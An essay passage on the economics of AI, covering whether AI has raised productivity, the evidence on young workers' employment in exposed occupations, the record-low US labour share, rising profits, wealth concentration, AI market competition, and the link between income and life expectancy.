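A second comparison is between industries that took up AI early, such as software and customer support, and those that did not, such as construction. If AI is raising productivity, output per hour should speed up sooner in the first group. Weak hiring or a busy economy would be hard to credit for that pattern, because they affect most industries at once. Manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter, according to Times of Oman, so the national rise came mainly from services. That is consistent with an effect from AI, but also with many other explanations.

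Data on training and reorganisation spending would test the J-curve. Uncounted investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising as a share of the economy. To hide one percentage point of productivity growth every year, it would have to rise by about 1% of GDP, or more than $300 billion, every year. Starting from the 5% of GDP in Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's model, it would reach 8% after three years. An increase that large should show up in company training budgets and in how managers spend their time, but executives who use AI for 1.5 hours a week don't seem to be making one. The J-curve may be hiding a few tenths of a point of growth, but much more than that is unlikely.

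David's kind of delay is harder to rule out because it requires no hidden investment, only firms that have not yet changed how they work. Researchers can still test it as use deepens. The executives forecast that AI will add about 1.4% to productivity over three years, or somewhat less than 0.5 points a year. If adjusted total factor productivity growth rose from 1.2% to about 1.7% a year and stayed there, with the heaviest users of AI leading, their forecast would look right. If growth were still near 1.2% after most firms had used agents heavily for several years, delay would no longer be a good explanation.

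## What AI has done to jobs so far

Most people live mainly on what they earn from work, so the third link in the chain, from productivity to ordinary incomes, depends heavily on jobs. By late 2026, AI had not caused widespread job losses in the United States. But young people were finding it harder to enter the occupations where AI can do the most, and economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

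### How automation takes work and creates it

Acemoglu and fellow economist Pascual Restrepo treat a job as a bundle of tasks. An accountant, for example, enters invoices, looks for errors and advises clients. In *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), they explain that automation hands some tasks to machines, which reduces the need for people, an effect they call displacement. Automation also makes the product cheaper, so customers may buy more of it, and firms then need more of the work people still do. Finally, a technology can create new tasks in which people have an advantage, such as checking an AI system's tax advice.

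In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks always raise the demand for labour, while automation can raise or lower it. They estimate that American employment grew more slowly in the three decades before their study partly because machines took over tasks faster, especially in manufacturing, and new tasks appeared more slowly.

Over a longer period, new work has been plentiful. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) built a database of new job titles covering eight decades and found that most Americans now work in specialities that did not exist in 1940.

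### When cheaper work means more jobs

Whether an occupation grows or shrinks depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 translators each translate 10 pages a day, for a total of 1,000. AI lets each of them translate 20, and competition between agencies halves the price. If customers now order 3,000 pages a day, the agencies need 150 translators. If customers order 1,500, the agencies need only 75, and 25 lose their jobs.

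Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the general rule for a competitive market. For small changes, with wages held steady, it is roughly

change in jobs (%) = (ε − 1) × change in output per worker (%).

Here ε is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If output per worker rises by 10%, the number of jobs rises by about 5% if ε is 1.5 and falls by about 5% if ε is 0.5.

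The same industry can go through both phases. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the mills needed more than three times as many workers. Cloth had been too expensive for many of the uses people had for it. By the middle of the twentieth century they had most of the cloth they wanted, and further price cuts added little to sales. American mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, although imports account for some of the later losses.

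The rule depends on competition. If the translation agencies had kept the old price and taken the savings as profit, customers would still have ordered 1,000 pages, and 50 translators could have done the work. The rule also depends on every extra page needing some human labour. Bessen thought in 2019 that machines rarely replaced people completely, but AI agents now carry out some tasks from start to finish. If an agent can translate a page without anyone needing to check it, even a huge increase in orders creates no work for translators.

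### Few losses overall

National figures do not yet show that AI has displaced workers on a large scale. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far and was creating some new occupations, according to the news agency IANS in *US* (2026). He also saw early signs that AI was replacing younger and less experienced workers in some sectors.

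Hiring has been weak, but employment has hardly changed, even among the young. In the first ten months of 2022, just before ChatGPT was released, 72.3% of Americans aged 22 to 25 had a job, compared with 72.0% between July 2025 and September 2026 (Meng and Chen, 2026, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*).

Workers' own accounts are similar. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned last summer. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6% said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI. But 3% of this sample is fewer than 40 people, and workers often don't know why they lost a job. Applicants who never hear back are even less likely to know whether AI was the reason.

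### The gap in American payroll records

The best-known evidence that AI has hurt young workers comes from the records of ADP, a company that runs the payroll for about one in six American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2025) used these records to track monthly employment in occupations ranked by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could in principle speed up. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to employment in less exposed ones. The paper allowed for changes that affected whole firms, so the fall did not simply reflect troubled companies cutting staff of every kind.

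Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised the estimate to 16% in their November 2025 version. The newest estimate, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), is 19% as of June 2026. It uses a different measure, which put the gap at 15% in July 2025, so the gap grew by about four percentage points in a year.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. For every 100 young people working in each group at the start, there were later 89 in the first and 110 in the second, and 89 is 19% below 110. Roughly half of this 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of the jobs in the more exposed ones disappeared.

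Several details fit the idea that AI is responsible. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work. Young workers have lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which AI learns easily. A new programmer may know a programming language well, but only an experienced colleague may know which part of the company's system tends to break. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay has changed little.

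Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some of the trends also began before generative AI came into wide use. The original 13% came from estimates that allow for changes in firms' overall hiring. With improved data, those estimates still point in the same direction but depend more on the choice of statistical method, so the 13% figure is less certain than it seemed in 2025.

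### Danish firms that use AI

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether workers use it. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard could check actual use because Statistics Denmark can send a survey to any Dane's official digital mailbox and link the answers to government records of pay and hours. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support specialists, journalists and office clerks.

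Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who had taken up chatbots with similar people who had not, before and after ChatGPT appeared. The average effect on pay and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out one larger than 2%. They found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations they studied, or among daily users.

The most important Danish result for the American debate concerns young workers. Denmark also has fewer of them in AI-exposed occupations than before, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut young workers' jobs any more than other workplaces had. Those workplaces should have cut more of these jobs if chatbots were replacing beginners. Comparing workplaces gives better evidence than comparing occupations, because other changes could have hurt a whole occupation at the same time.

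This evidence isn't conclusive, because the records end in December 2024, before most firms had AI agents. Comparing workplaces can also miss harm to employment at firms that haven't adopted AI. An adopting firm might take customers from a rival that then stops hiring, or a firm without AI might delay hiring because it expects to buy AI later.

Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that American firms adopting AI did hire fewer junior staff. They identified adopters by job advertisements that mentioned AI skills. Such firms may use AI more heavily than a Danish office that gives its clerks a chatbot, which could explain why the results differ. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job advertisements are a good guide to who uses AI. Meng and Chen, however, cite research linking GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, to more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

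The Danish survey also found that some chatbot users had taken on new kinds of work because of AI, such as reviewing its output. About 8% had done so where employers had done nothing to promote AI, compared with about 17% where employers had promoted it. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. They were too few to raise average earnings, and people who successfully change careers may have been unusually ambitious to begin with.

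### The same pattern in earlier recessions

Meng and Chen found in government data that the American pattern was not new. They measured employment after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, when there were no chatbots, in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI. The table converts their estimates, which cover 21 states, into percentages.

| Change in employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 2022 to late 2025 |
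|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Young workers' relative loss in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

The last row compares how young people's employment changed in exposed and other industries, then adjusts for the same difference among older workers. In the latest period, young employment in exposed industries was 20% lower than if it had kept pace with other industries. The same gap for older workers was about 5%. Dividing 0.80 by 0.95 gives 0.84, a relative loss of 16% for young workers.

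Under the likelihood test described earlier, the size of the latest gap alone is poor evidence that AI caused it, because young people's relative losses in these industries were about as large in two periods when AI could not have been the cause. But both earlier gaps came with recessions, and the United States had no recession between 2022 and 2025. In ordinary three-year periods between 2004 and 2019, the gap nearly always lay between −8% and +9%. So something unusual has happened to young workers, although AI is only one possible cause. The gap is less striking when Meng and Chen compare industries within the same broad sector, which suggests that whole sectors may have been in trouble.

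Their second source, the government's monthly household survey, gives weaker evidence. Up to June 2025 it showed a gap of only about 2% for the most exposed occupations, while the payroll records already showed a large one. From July 2025 to September 2026 the gap was about 12%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had not fallen by then, but it had grown by 8% elsewhere. When Meng and Chen gave every combination of occupation and state equal weight, the gap shrank to 2%, too small to distinguish from zero.

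The timing in the survey is consistent with better AI being the cause, since agents improved greatly in late 2025. But the survey was too small to reliably detect gaps below about 11% in the period up to June 2025, so a smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed then.

### Interest rates and over-hiring

Technology companies hired quickly during the pandemic, when people were spending more online and borrowing was cheap. The Federal Reserve then raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by the summer of 2023. ChatGPT came out while rates were rising, so any effect of AI on jobs would have started at about the same time as a slump after the hiring boom.

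Higher interest rates can hurt beginners most because training them is an investment. Suppose a graduate costs a firm $50,000 more than the graduate produces in the first year, then earns the firm an extra $54,000 in the second. If the firm borrows the $50,000 at 4%, it owes $52,000 and comes out $2,000 ahead. At 9%, it owes $54,500 and loses $500, so it does not hire. An experienced worker who is useful from the first week is worth hiring at either rate.

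Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap remains when they account for how sensitive different occupations are to interest rates, and that it was still widening in mid-2026, well after rates had peaked. Over-hiring doesn't fully explain the decline either, they argue, because by November 2022 young workers in exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to their peers, and they have since fallen below it. Meng and Chen also tried to test the effect of interest rates, but their measure was too weak to rule it out. Rates and over-hiring probably explain part of the decline, particularly at the start, but they explain less convincingly why it continued into 2026.

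### Graduates looking for work

Irene Chang, who graduated in engineering from Georgia Tech in May 2026, told NPR that she had sent about 450 applications and had 19 interviews but no offers (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026). Recent graduates have a higher unemployment rate than workers as a whole.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, however, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in summer 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. They examined June, July and August, when new graduates enter the job market and their unemployment is usually highest. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but it still did not rise significantly in 2026.

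This can be true even if exposed occupations are taking fewer beginners, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop or a hospital and no longer count as unemployed. Young people's employment has grown in less exposed occupations, which fits that explanation. These graduates may still lose pay and career prospects, which the unemployment rate does not measure.

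### Why employers' reasons for layoffs are weak evidence

Analysts add up the job cuts that companies attribute to AI, but the totals are hard to interpret because employers have reasons to mention AI whether or not it is doing the work of the people they cut. Blaming AI lets a chief executive sound modern and efficient instead of admitting to having hired too many people. Marc Andreessen, quoted by Fairlie and Wu, says that AI was not good enough before December 2025 to do the jobs that firms were cutting. He invests in AI companies and would prefer that the public not blame them for layoffs, but employers do have the incentive he describes.

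In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. The following year its chief executive said the company had put too much weight on cost and quality had suffered, and it began recruiting people for customer service again. Klarna was preparing to go public at the time, so it had good reason to impress investors.

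A firm may also lay people off to pay for chips and data centres. AI is then a cause of the job losses, even though it hasn't taken over the work. Other firms may not disclose AI's role in layoffs, to avoid angering staff and customers, which would make the totals too low.

Even honest layoff announcements would miss most of the change in the payroll records. If 50 people quit or retire and their company doesn't replace them because it now has AI, the company has 50 fewer jobs but no layoffs to announce.

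### Comparison with earlier technologies

When power looms destroyed the established trade of handloom cotton weaving, the weavers' pay collapsed. AI has so far had little effect on the pay of people who already have jobs, and any harm it has done seems to have fallen mainly on people trying to get hired.

New tasks have also appeared sooner than the historical pattern would suggest. Danish workers were reporting them within two years of ChatGPT's release, but most are additions to existing jobs. The new specialities in Autor and colleagues' database took decades to employ large numbers of people, so the scarcity of new AI occupations in 2026 is weak evidence of how many there will eventually be.

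Most firms still use AI so lightly that it would displace few workers under any economic system, so the low number of job losses is not yet evidence in favour of markets. A better test will come when firms use AI agents for much of the working week. The most useful evidence would be records of whom each employer hires, replaces and dismisses, starting from before it adopted AI.

Entry-level jobs deserve the closest attention because people learn in them. A firm that trains a beginner pays the whole cost, but a competitor can hire that person away a few years later. Each firm therefore has a reason to leave training to others, and a stronger one if AI can do the routine work that used to cover part of a beginner's wages. Every firm's decision could be profitable while the industry trains too few people to replace its experienced staff.

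## Who receives the income: wages, profits and wealth

Few Americans have lost a job to AI so far, but having a job doesn't guarantee a share of the gains from higher productivity. The third link in the chain holds only if pay rises along with output per hour. In 2026 workers' share of American income fell to its lowest level on record, although most of the decline happened before AI could have caused it.

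### From output per hour to pay

Average hourly pay, measured by what it can buy, depends on three things:

real hourly pay = labour share × real output per hour × (prices of what businesses produce / prices of what consumers buy).

Economists call this an identity because it is true by definition. The price ratio matters because workers rarely buy what they make. Their pay can lag behind output when the goods they make become cheaper relative to the goods they buy, as happened in industrial Britain.

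Numbers used in the identity should all come from one edition of the data, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps revising its series. Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* reports a record low that was higher than the one the Bureau had announced in January, because the Bureau had since revised that earlier figure upward. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, compares the 2026 record low with a labour share of 63.9% in early 2000, but the 2000 figure comes from an edition published in 2017.

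A safer starting point is the average for the 1990s. Scheid (2026), in *Labor share of economic growth hits new low*, puts that average at 61.7% and the share in early 2026 at 54.1%. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.877. If output per hour grew at its long-run average of 2.1% a year, it rose by about 90% between the mid-1990s and 2026. Had the two kinds of prices moved together, real pay would have risen by

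0.877 × 1.90 = 1.67,

or about 67%. If consumer prices rose 10% more than businesses' own prices, an invented figure, the gain would have been only about 52%. Either way, the lower labour share cost the average worker about an eighth of the pay that the same output would once have brought. The third link has weakened since the 1990s, but it hasn't broken.

The identity also works for growth rates. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein explains that the percentage change in the labour share is roughly pay growth minus inflation minus productivity growth. If pay rises by 3%, prices by 3% and productivity by 2%, the share falls by about 2%, for example from 54% to 53%. A burst of inflation can therefore lower the labour share even if no new machines are introduced.

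Bernstein quotes figures from Greg Ip of the Wall Street Journal showing that hourly wages had risen by 3% since the end of 2019, after inflation, while profits had risen by 50%. Output per hour grew by about 14% over those years. The fall in the labour share explains only a small part of the gap between wages and output. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) puts that fall at 1.6 percentage points since before the pandemic, enough to reduce pay by about 3%. The rest of the gap must come from differences between the prices used to adjust wages and output for inflation, and from what counts as pay, since hourly wages leave out benefits and most bonuses.

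Bernstein recommends comparing productivity with the median worker's pay, because an average doesn't show differences between workers. Median pay has fallen further behind productivity than average pay has.

### Two record lows

In the second quarter of 2026 the labour share of American business output was 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960.

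The Commerce Department publishes a second measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, which is the total earned from producing the country's GDP. This share fell to 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

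| | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Latest figure | 52.8%, second quarter of 2026 | 49.6%, third quarter of 2026 |
| Part of the economy | Businesses other than farms | Everything, including government and housing |
| Self-employed people's work | Counts an estimate as labour income | Counts none of it as employees' pay |
| Worn-out equipment | Not subtracted from income | Not subtracted from income |

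The two figures differ mainly because they cover different parts of the economy. Gross domestic income includes the rent that homeowners would pay if they were tenants. Almost none of that rent goes to employees, so including it lowers the second figure. Including government raises that figure, because most of what statisticians record as government output is the pay of public employees.

Labour's measured share of income also depends on how the self-employed are treated. Suppose a plumber who works alone earns $80,000 for 1,500 hours of work. The Commerce Department includes the $80,000 in total income but counts none of it as employees' pay. The Bureau assumes that the plumber's time is worth what businesses pay their employees. If that is $45 an hour, it would count $67,500 as labour income and the other $12,500 as a return to capital.

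Tax law also distorts the measured labour share. Changes over recent decades made it cheaper for many owners to take their earnings as business profit, which they report on their personal tax returns, than as salary. A doctor who owns a clinic might once have taken a salary of $400,000 and now take $150,000 in salary and $250,000 in profit. The doctor does the same work for the same money, but the measured labour share falls. The economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, whose work Bernstein summarises, estimate that such relabelling explains about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share since 2000. Most of the relabelling is in professional services, finance and health care.

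Depreciation, the wearing out of equipment, can lower both measures without making owners any richer. Suppose an economy earns $100 and must spend $15 replacing old machines. If workers get 60% of the remaining $85, they receive $51, or 51% of the original $100. If machines then wear out faster and replacement costs $20, workers get 60% of $80, which is $48. The published labour share drops to 48%, but owners' income also falls, from $34 to $32. AI chips go out of date within a few years, whereas office buildings last for decades, so some of the income that statisticians credit to the owners of data centres will only pay for replacement chips.

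These problems don't account for all of the fall in the labor share. In *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline*, a brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Garga and Olivei (2026) find that the decline since the pandemic appears under different measures and definitions.

### Record profits

Much of the income that no longer goes to workers becomes company profits. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, finds that profits after tax reached 12.2% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from 10.7% at the end of 2024 and 5.8% in 2000. He calculates that the increase since 2000 is worth $2.1 trillion a year, or $15,400 per American household.

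Workers didn't lose all of that. Profits were unusually low in 2000, after a long boom had pushed up wages. Part of the later rise in after-tax profits came from Congress cutting the main corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in 2017. American companies' profits also include foreign earnings. Baker's figures show that owners have done very well, but they overstate how much workers would have received if nothing had changed.

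In *The Labor Share Fell. So What?*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) questions whether a falling labour share means that income has moved from workers to owners. His doubt is reasonable, because if investors earn money from new services while everyone's pay stays the same, the labour share falls even though no one's income has fallen. But the third link would still fail, since the economy would have grown while workers gained nothing.

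### How much AI can have caused

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, dates the start of the fall in the labour share to 2001, 21 years before ChatGPT appeared. In a November 2026 speech at Yale University, he said the share had stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until then (EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026)).

The share fell by 7.6 percentage points between the 1990s and early 2026. The New York Fed estimates that 1.6 of those points came after the pandemic began, so even if AI had caused all of the recent decline, it would account for only about a fifth of the total. Including the drop in the second quarter of 2026 raises that rough upper limit to perhaps 30%.

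The true figure is probably far below the ceiling. Most firms still use AI too little to change the national totals. Phillips quotes Michael Feroli, a JPMorgan economist, who finds that the return on companies' capital shifted upwards around the pandemic, before chatbots were in use. Profits since 2019 have also risen sharply in industries that have little to do with AI. Baker calculates that they rose by 303% in computers and electronics, which fits an AI boom, but by 590% in fossil fuels.

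Oil prices also help to explain the latest drop. According to Roytburg, pay rose at an annual rate of 2.6% in the second quarter, but oil-driven inflation over the spring and summer left real pay flat or slightly lower. By the growth form of the identity, such weak real pay growth lowers the labour share regardless of AI's effect.

The New York Fed's economists found that the decline in the labour share has followed the pattern of earlier recoveries. A country's labour share can fall because industries pay a smaller share of their income to workers, or because output moves from industries that need many workers, such as health care, to ones that need few. They attributed the whole decline in the payroll share, which excludes benefits, between 2019 and 2024 to changes within industries.

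That result bears on the economist Paul Krugman's argument in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026) that investment in AI holds down wages even where AI replaces nobody. A data centre needs a lot of capital but very few workers, so spending money on one instead of on a factory or houses reduces demand for workers. He expects slower wage growth, and perhaps falling real wages, but not mass unemployment.

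None of the decline up to 2024 came from output moving towards industries that need few workers, which suggests that Krugman's mechanism was not a major cause. Spending on data centres has grown enormously since then, so the mechanism is plausible for 2026 and later. It would hurt workers before AI had made any of them more productive.

### Technology, concentration and bargaining power

Barr listed three explanations for the longer decline: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power. Research supports all of them to some extent.

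There is good evidence that technology has contributed to the fall in labour's share of income. When a machine takes over a task, the income from that task goes to the machine's owner instead of a worker. Garga and Olivei tested whether technology or market power could explain the decline across industries since the pandemic, and found that technology played some role. They also note that labour shares have fallen in both rich and developing countries. A fall this widespread is easier to explain by technology or trade than by anything specific to American politics.

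Trade is an important rival explanation, because China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, just as the American labour share was beginning to fall. An earlier Boston Fed brief, *Productivity Improvements and Markup Normalization Can Support Further Wage Gains*, lists China's rise among the possible causes. It also notes that the labour share was fairly stable in the 2010s, which suggests that some of those causes had largely stopped pushing it down.

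Concentration lowers the labour share when it lets a company charge more without paying more. Suppose a firm sells a product for $100 and pays $60 in wages. If its rivals disappear and it raises the price to $110, the labour share falls to about 55% even though nobody's wages were cut. A company can also grow dominant by being efficient. If such a "superstar" firm pays 40% of its income in wages and takes customers from firms that pay 60%, the industry's labour share falls. Such shifts would count as changes within an industry in the New York Fed's figures, so those figures don't rule them out.

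For the years since the pandemic, Garga and Olivei find only limited evidence that market power rose independently of technology. They do not rule out that technology itself made some firms more powerful.

Cauvel and Pacitti (2021), in *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share*, argue that trade, technology and concentration reduce labor's share of income mainly by weakening workers' bargaining power. They measure that power by the cost of losing a job. Workers who could find another job in two weeks can refuse a bad offer that they would probably have to accept if the search took six months and the new job paid less. The threat of moving a factory abroad or installing a machine can hold down pay even if the employer never carries it out.

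The simplest version of this argument, which blames the decline of unions, doesn't fit the timing well. Union membership fell from about 20% of American employees in 1983 to about 13% in 2000, while the labour share hardly changed, averaging 62.4% in the 1980s and 61.7% in the 1990s. The labour share also fell in the 2020s when unemployment was low, although low unemployment usually strengthens workers' bargaining power. Weak unions may still have mattered later, by leaving workers with little protection when trade and automation put pressure on their pay.

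The causes work together, so nobody can say exactly how much each one contributed. But the record is evidence against the strongest claim for capitalism, that markets alone are enough. If they were, pay should have kept up with productivity even where workers had little power to demand it. Pay roughly kept pace for half a century after the Second World War, when unions were stronger for much of the time, but it has not done so since about 2001.

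### Who owns the capital

A lower labour share would matter less if everyone owned a similar amount of capital, because people would get back as investors what they lost as workers. The Fed's 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances, which Barr's speech drew on, shows that capital ownership in the United States is far from equal.

| Households | Share of American wealth, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Richest 0.1% | About one-sixth |
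| Richest 1% | About a third |
| Richest 10% | Nearly three-quarters |
| Poorest 50% | About 2% |

The median household had $215,000 in wealth, and a household needed $16.3 million to enter the top 1%. Barr estimated that the 400 richest Americans held roughly 4% of all wealth, up from 3% in 2022. The survey leaves out Social Security and traditional company pensions, which matter most to people with little else, so it makes the poorer half look somewhat worse off than it is.

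Wages are far more evenly spread than wealth. Suppose the poorer half of households earns 15% of all wages, an invented figure, and households receive capital income in proportion to their wealth. If $100 billion a year moves from wages to capital, the poorer half loses $15 billion in pay and gains $2 billion in capital income. The richest tenth receives nearly $75 billion of the new capital income. Owners who reinvest their gains will have a larger claim on the next year's income.

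How much a household gains also depends on the kind of wealth it owns. Households between the middle and the top tenth have much of their money in their homes, and own only 17% of publicly traded shares by value. Barr said housing had risen in value more slowly than businesses. A boom in AI shares therefore does little for most middle-class households, except those with large retirement accounts.

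The labour share doesn't capture wealth gained from rising share prices, because national income excludes those gains. Anthropic's founders each own ordinary shares worth almost $20 billion, and most of that wealth never appeared in the statistics as profit or wages. AI could therefore widen the wealth gap considerably even if the labour share stopped falling.

### The 2% estimate

The best evidence that innovation enriches ordinary people comes from William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), which estimated that innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices and better products.

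Nordhaus looked at how productivity gains affected profits and prices across American business. He estimated that firms at first kept about 7% of the value of an innovation, and judged that competition wore this extra profit away at about 20% a year. Suppose an innovation saves the country $100 million every year. The innovator keeps $7 million in the first year and $5.6 million in the second, and by the tenth year keeps less than $1 million, while the country goes on saving $100 million. If money in later years counts for less, discounted at 9% a year, the innovator's total comes to

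26.3 / 1,211 = 2.2%

of the whole, with both amounts in millions of dollars.

Competition can make the third link work without unions or new laws. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make shoes profits until its rivals copy it and cut their prices, and then everyone who buys shoes is a little richer. In the pay identity, the gain appears as higher output per hour, and workers share in it as long as the labour share does not fall.

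But the estimate doesn't show that workers always benefit. Low prices help people as buyers, but someone whose job has disappeared may lose far more in pay than they save on cheaper shoes. Nordhaus inferred the value of innovation from productivity growth, some of which came from public research, so firms may have kept more than 2% of the value of their own inventions. His data also end in 2001, just as the labour share began to fall. Profits have since taken a much larger part of the economy, which makes it doubtful that innovators still keep so little.

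### Whether AI companies will keep more

Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its offering price. If that were 2.2% of the total value the company will create, the total would be about $68 trillion, or roughly twice a year's American GDP. This comparison is somewhat exaggerated, because part of the price reflects an ordinary return on the money people have invested. Even so, investors seem to expect AI to be enormously valuable, or AI companies to keep more of the value than earlier innovators did, though they could also be paying too much.

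Prices so far have followed Nordhaus's pattern. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents by October 2024. Tokens are the fragments of words in which companies measure use. Customers who wanted the best model available saved less, because companies kept introducing better ones at higher prices.

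Barr thinks competition has kept access to AI fairly broad. According to IANS, he also said that some businesses may be able to meet most of their needs with smaller models, which many companies can supply. If that continues, he expects AI to become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", as the internet did (Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026)). Models that anyone can download also help, because a company that charges too much will lose customers to a free rival.

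In an earlier speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026) described the forces working the other way. He drew on a paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, which argues that AI has features that have concentrated markets before. The main one is that building a leading model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs little. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and $50 a year for each customer. To break even within a year, a company with 100 million customers has to charge each of them $150, while a company with 10 million has to charge $1,050.

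Competition between companies with equally good models is also unstable under these conditions. If there are three such companies, each gains by taking a customer from the others at any price above $50, so prices fall towards $50 and none of them recovers the $10 billion. Investors may cover the losses for a while, which may partly explain today's low prices, but eventually some companies will give up or merge, and the survivors can raise prices. Downloadable models would limit how far prices could rise, as long as someone kept paying to develop them.

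Barr also worries that AI can speed up the development of better AI. In most industries a leader's advantage shrinks as rivals copy it. If the company with the best model can use it to build the next one faster, its lead could grow instead, and Nordhaus's 20% yearly erosion of profits would slow or stop. Barr presents this as a possibility, not a forecast. For now, several leading companies remain close together, which suggests the advantage isn't yet decisive.

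The suppliers of AI companies face less competition than the AI companies do, so they can make high profits even when AI companies are in a price war. Nvidia sells most of the chips that train large models, and in the year to January 2025 it made a profit of about $73 billion on sales of $130 billion. TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to make. The research firm Synergy estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had over 60% of the world cloud computing market.

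These positions may not last. Nvidia's margins give Google and Amazon a strong reason to design their own chips, and both now do. Gregory Daco, the EY-Parthenon economist, told Roytburg that large firms usually capture the gains from a new technology first. A few technology companies did so in the 1990s, but cheaper software soon spread through the economy and wages rose. Roytburg says there is no guarantee that AI will follow the same timetable, and notes that the AI boom needs an unusually large amount of capital.

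Cheap AI also helps ordinary people only if the businesses that buy it have competitors of their own. Suppose an accountant charges $300 for a tax return, and AI cuts the cost of preparing it from $200 to $50. In a city with hundreds of accountants, clients can shop around, and the fee will fall to a little over $50. In a town with a single accountant and no good alternative online, the fee can stay at $300 while the profit on each return rises from $100 to $250. The gain then goes to the owner of the practice, even if the AI companies compete fiercely.

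## Whether the gains improve health, learning and daily life

Even if AI's gains reach ordinary people as higher pay or lower prices, the argument for capitalism depends on a fourth link, that higher incomes improve people's lives. Richer people do live longer, but income explains less of the long rise in lifespans than it seems to. AI also complicates this link because a free chatbot could improve someone's life without raising their income.

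### The Preston curve

In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person. The resulting line, now called the Preston curve, climbs steeply among poor countries and flattens among rich ones. A rough formula for it is

life expectancy = a + b × ln(income).

If b were 6, a value made up for illustration, each doubling of income would be associated with about four more years of life. An extra $1,000 a year would be associated with about four more years in a country where people earn $1,000, but less than two months in one where they earn $40,000.

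The whole curve moved up between the 1930s and the 1960s. Preston's *Mortality and development revisited* (1985) puts life expectancy at a given income 9.7 years higher in the 1960s than in the 1930s, which appears in the formula as an increase in *a*. Income growth alone would have moved countries along the curve without shifting it, so something other than income was also raising life expectancy.

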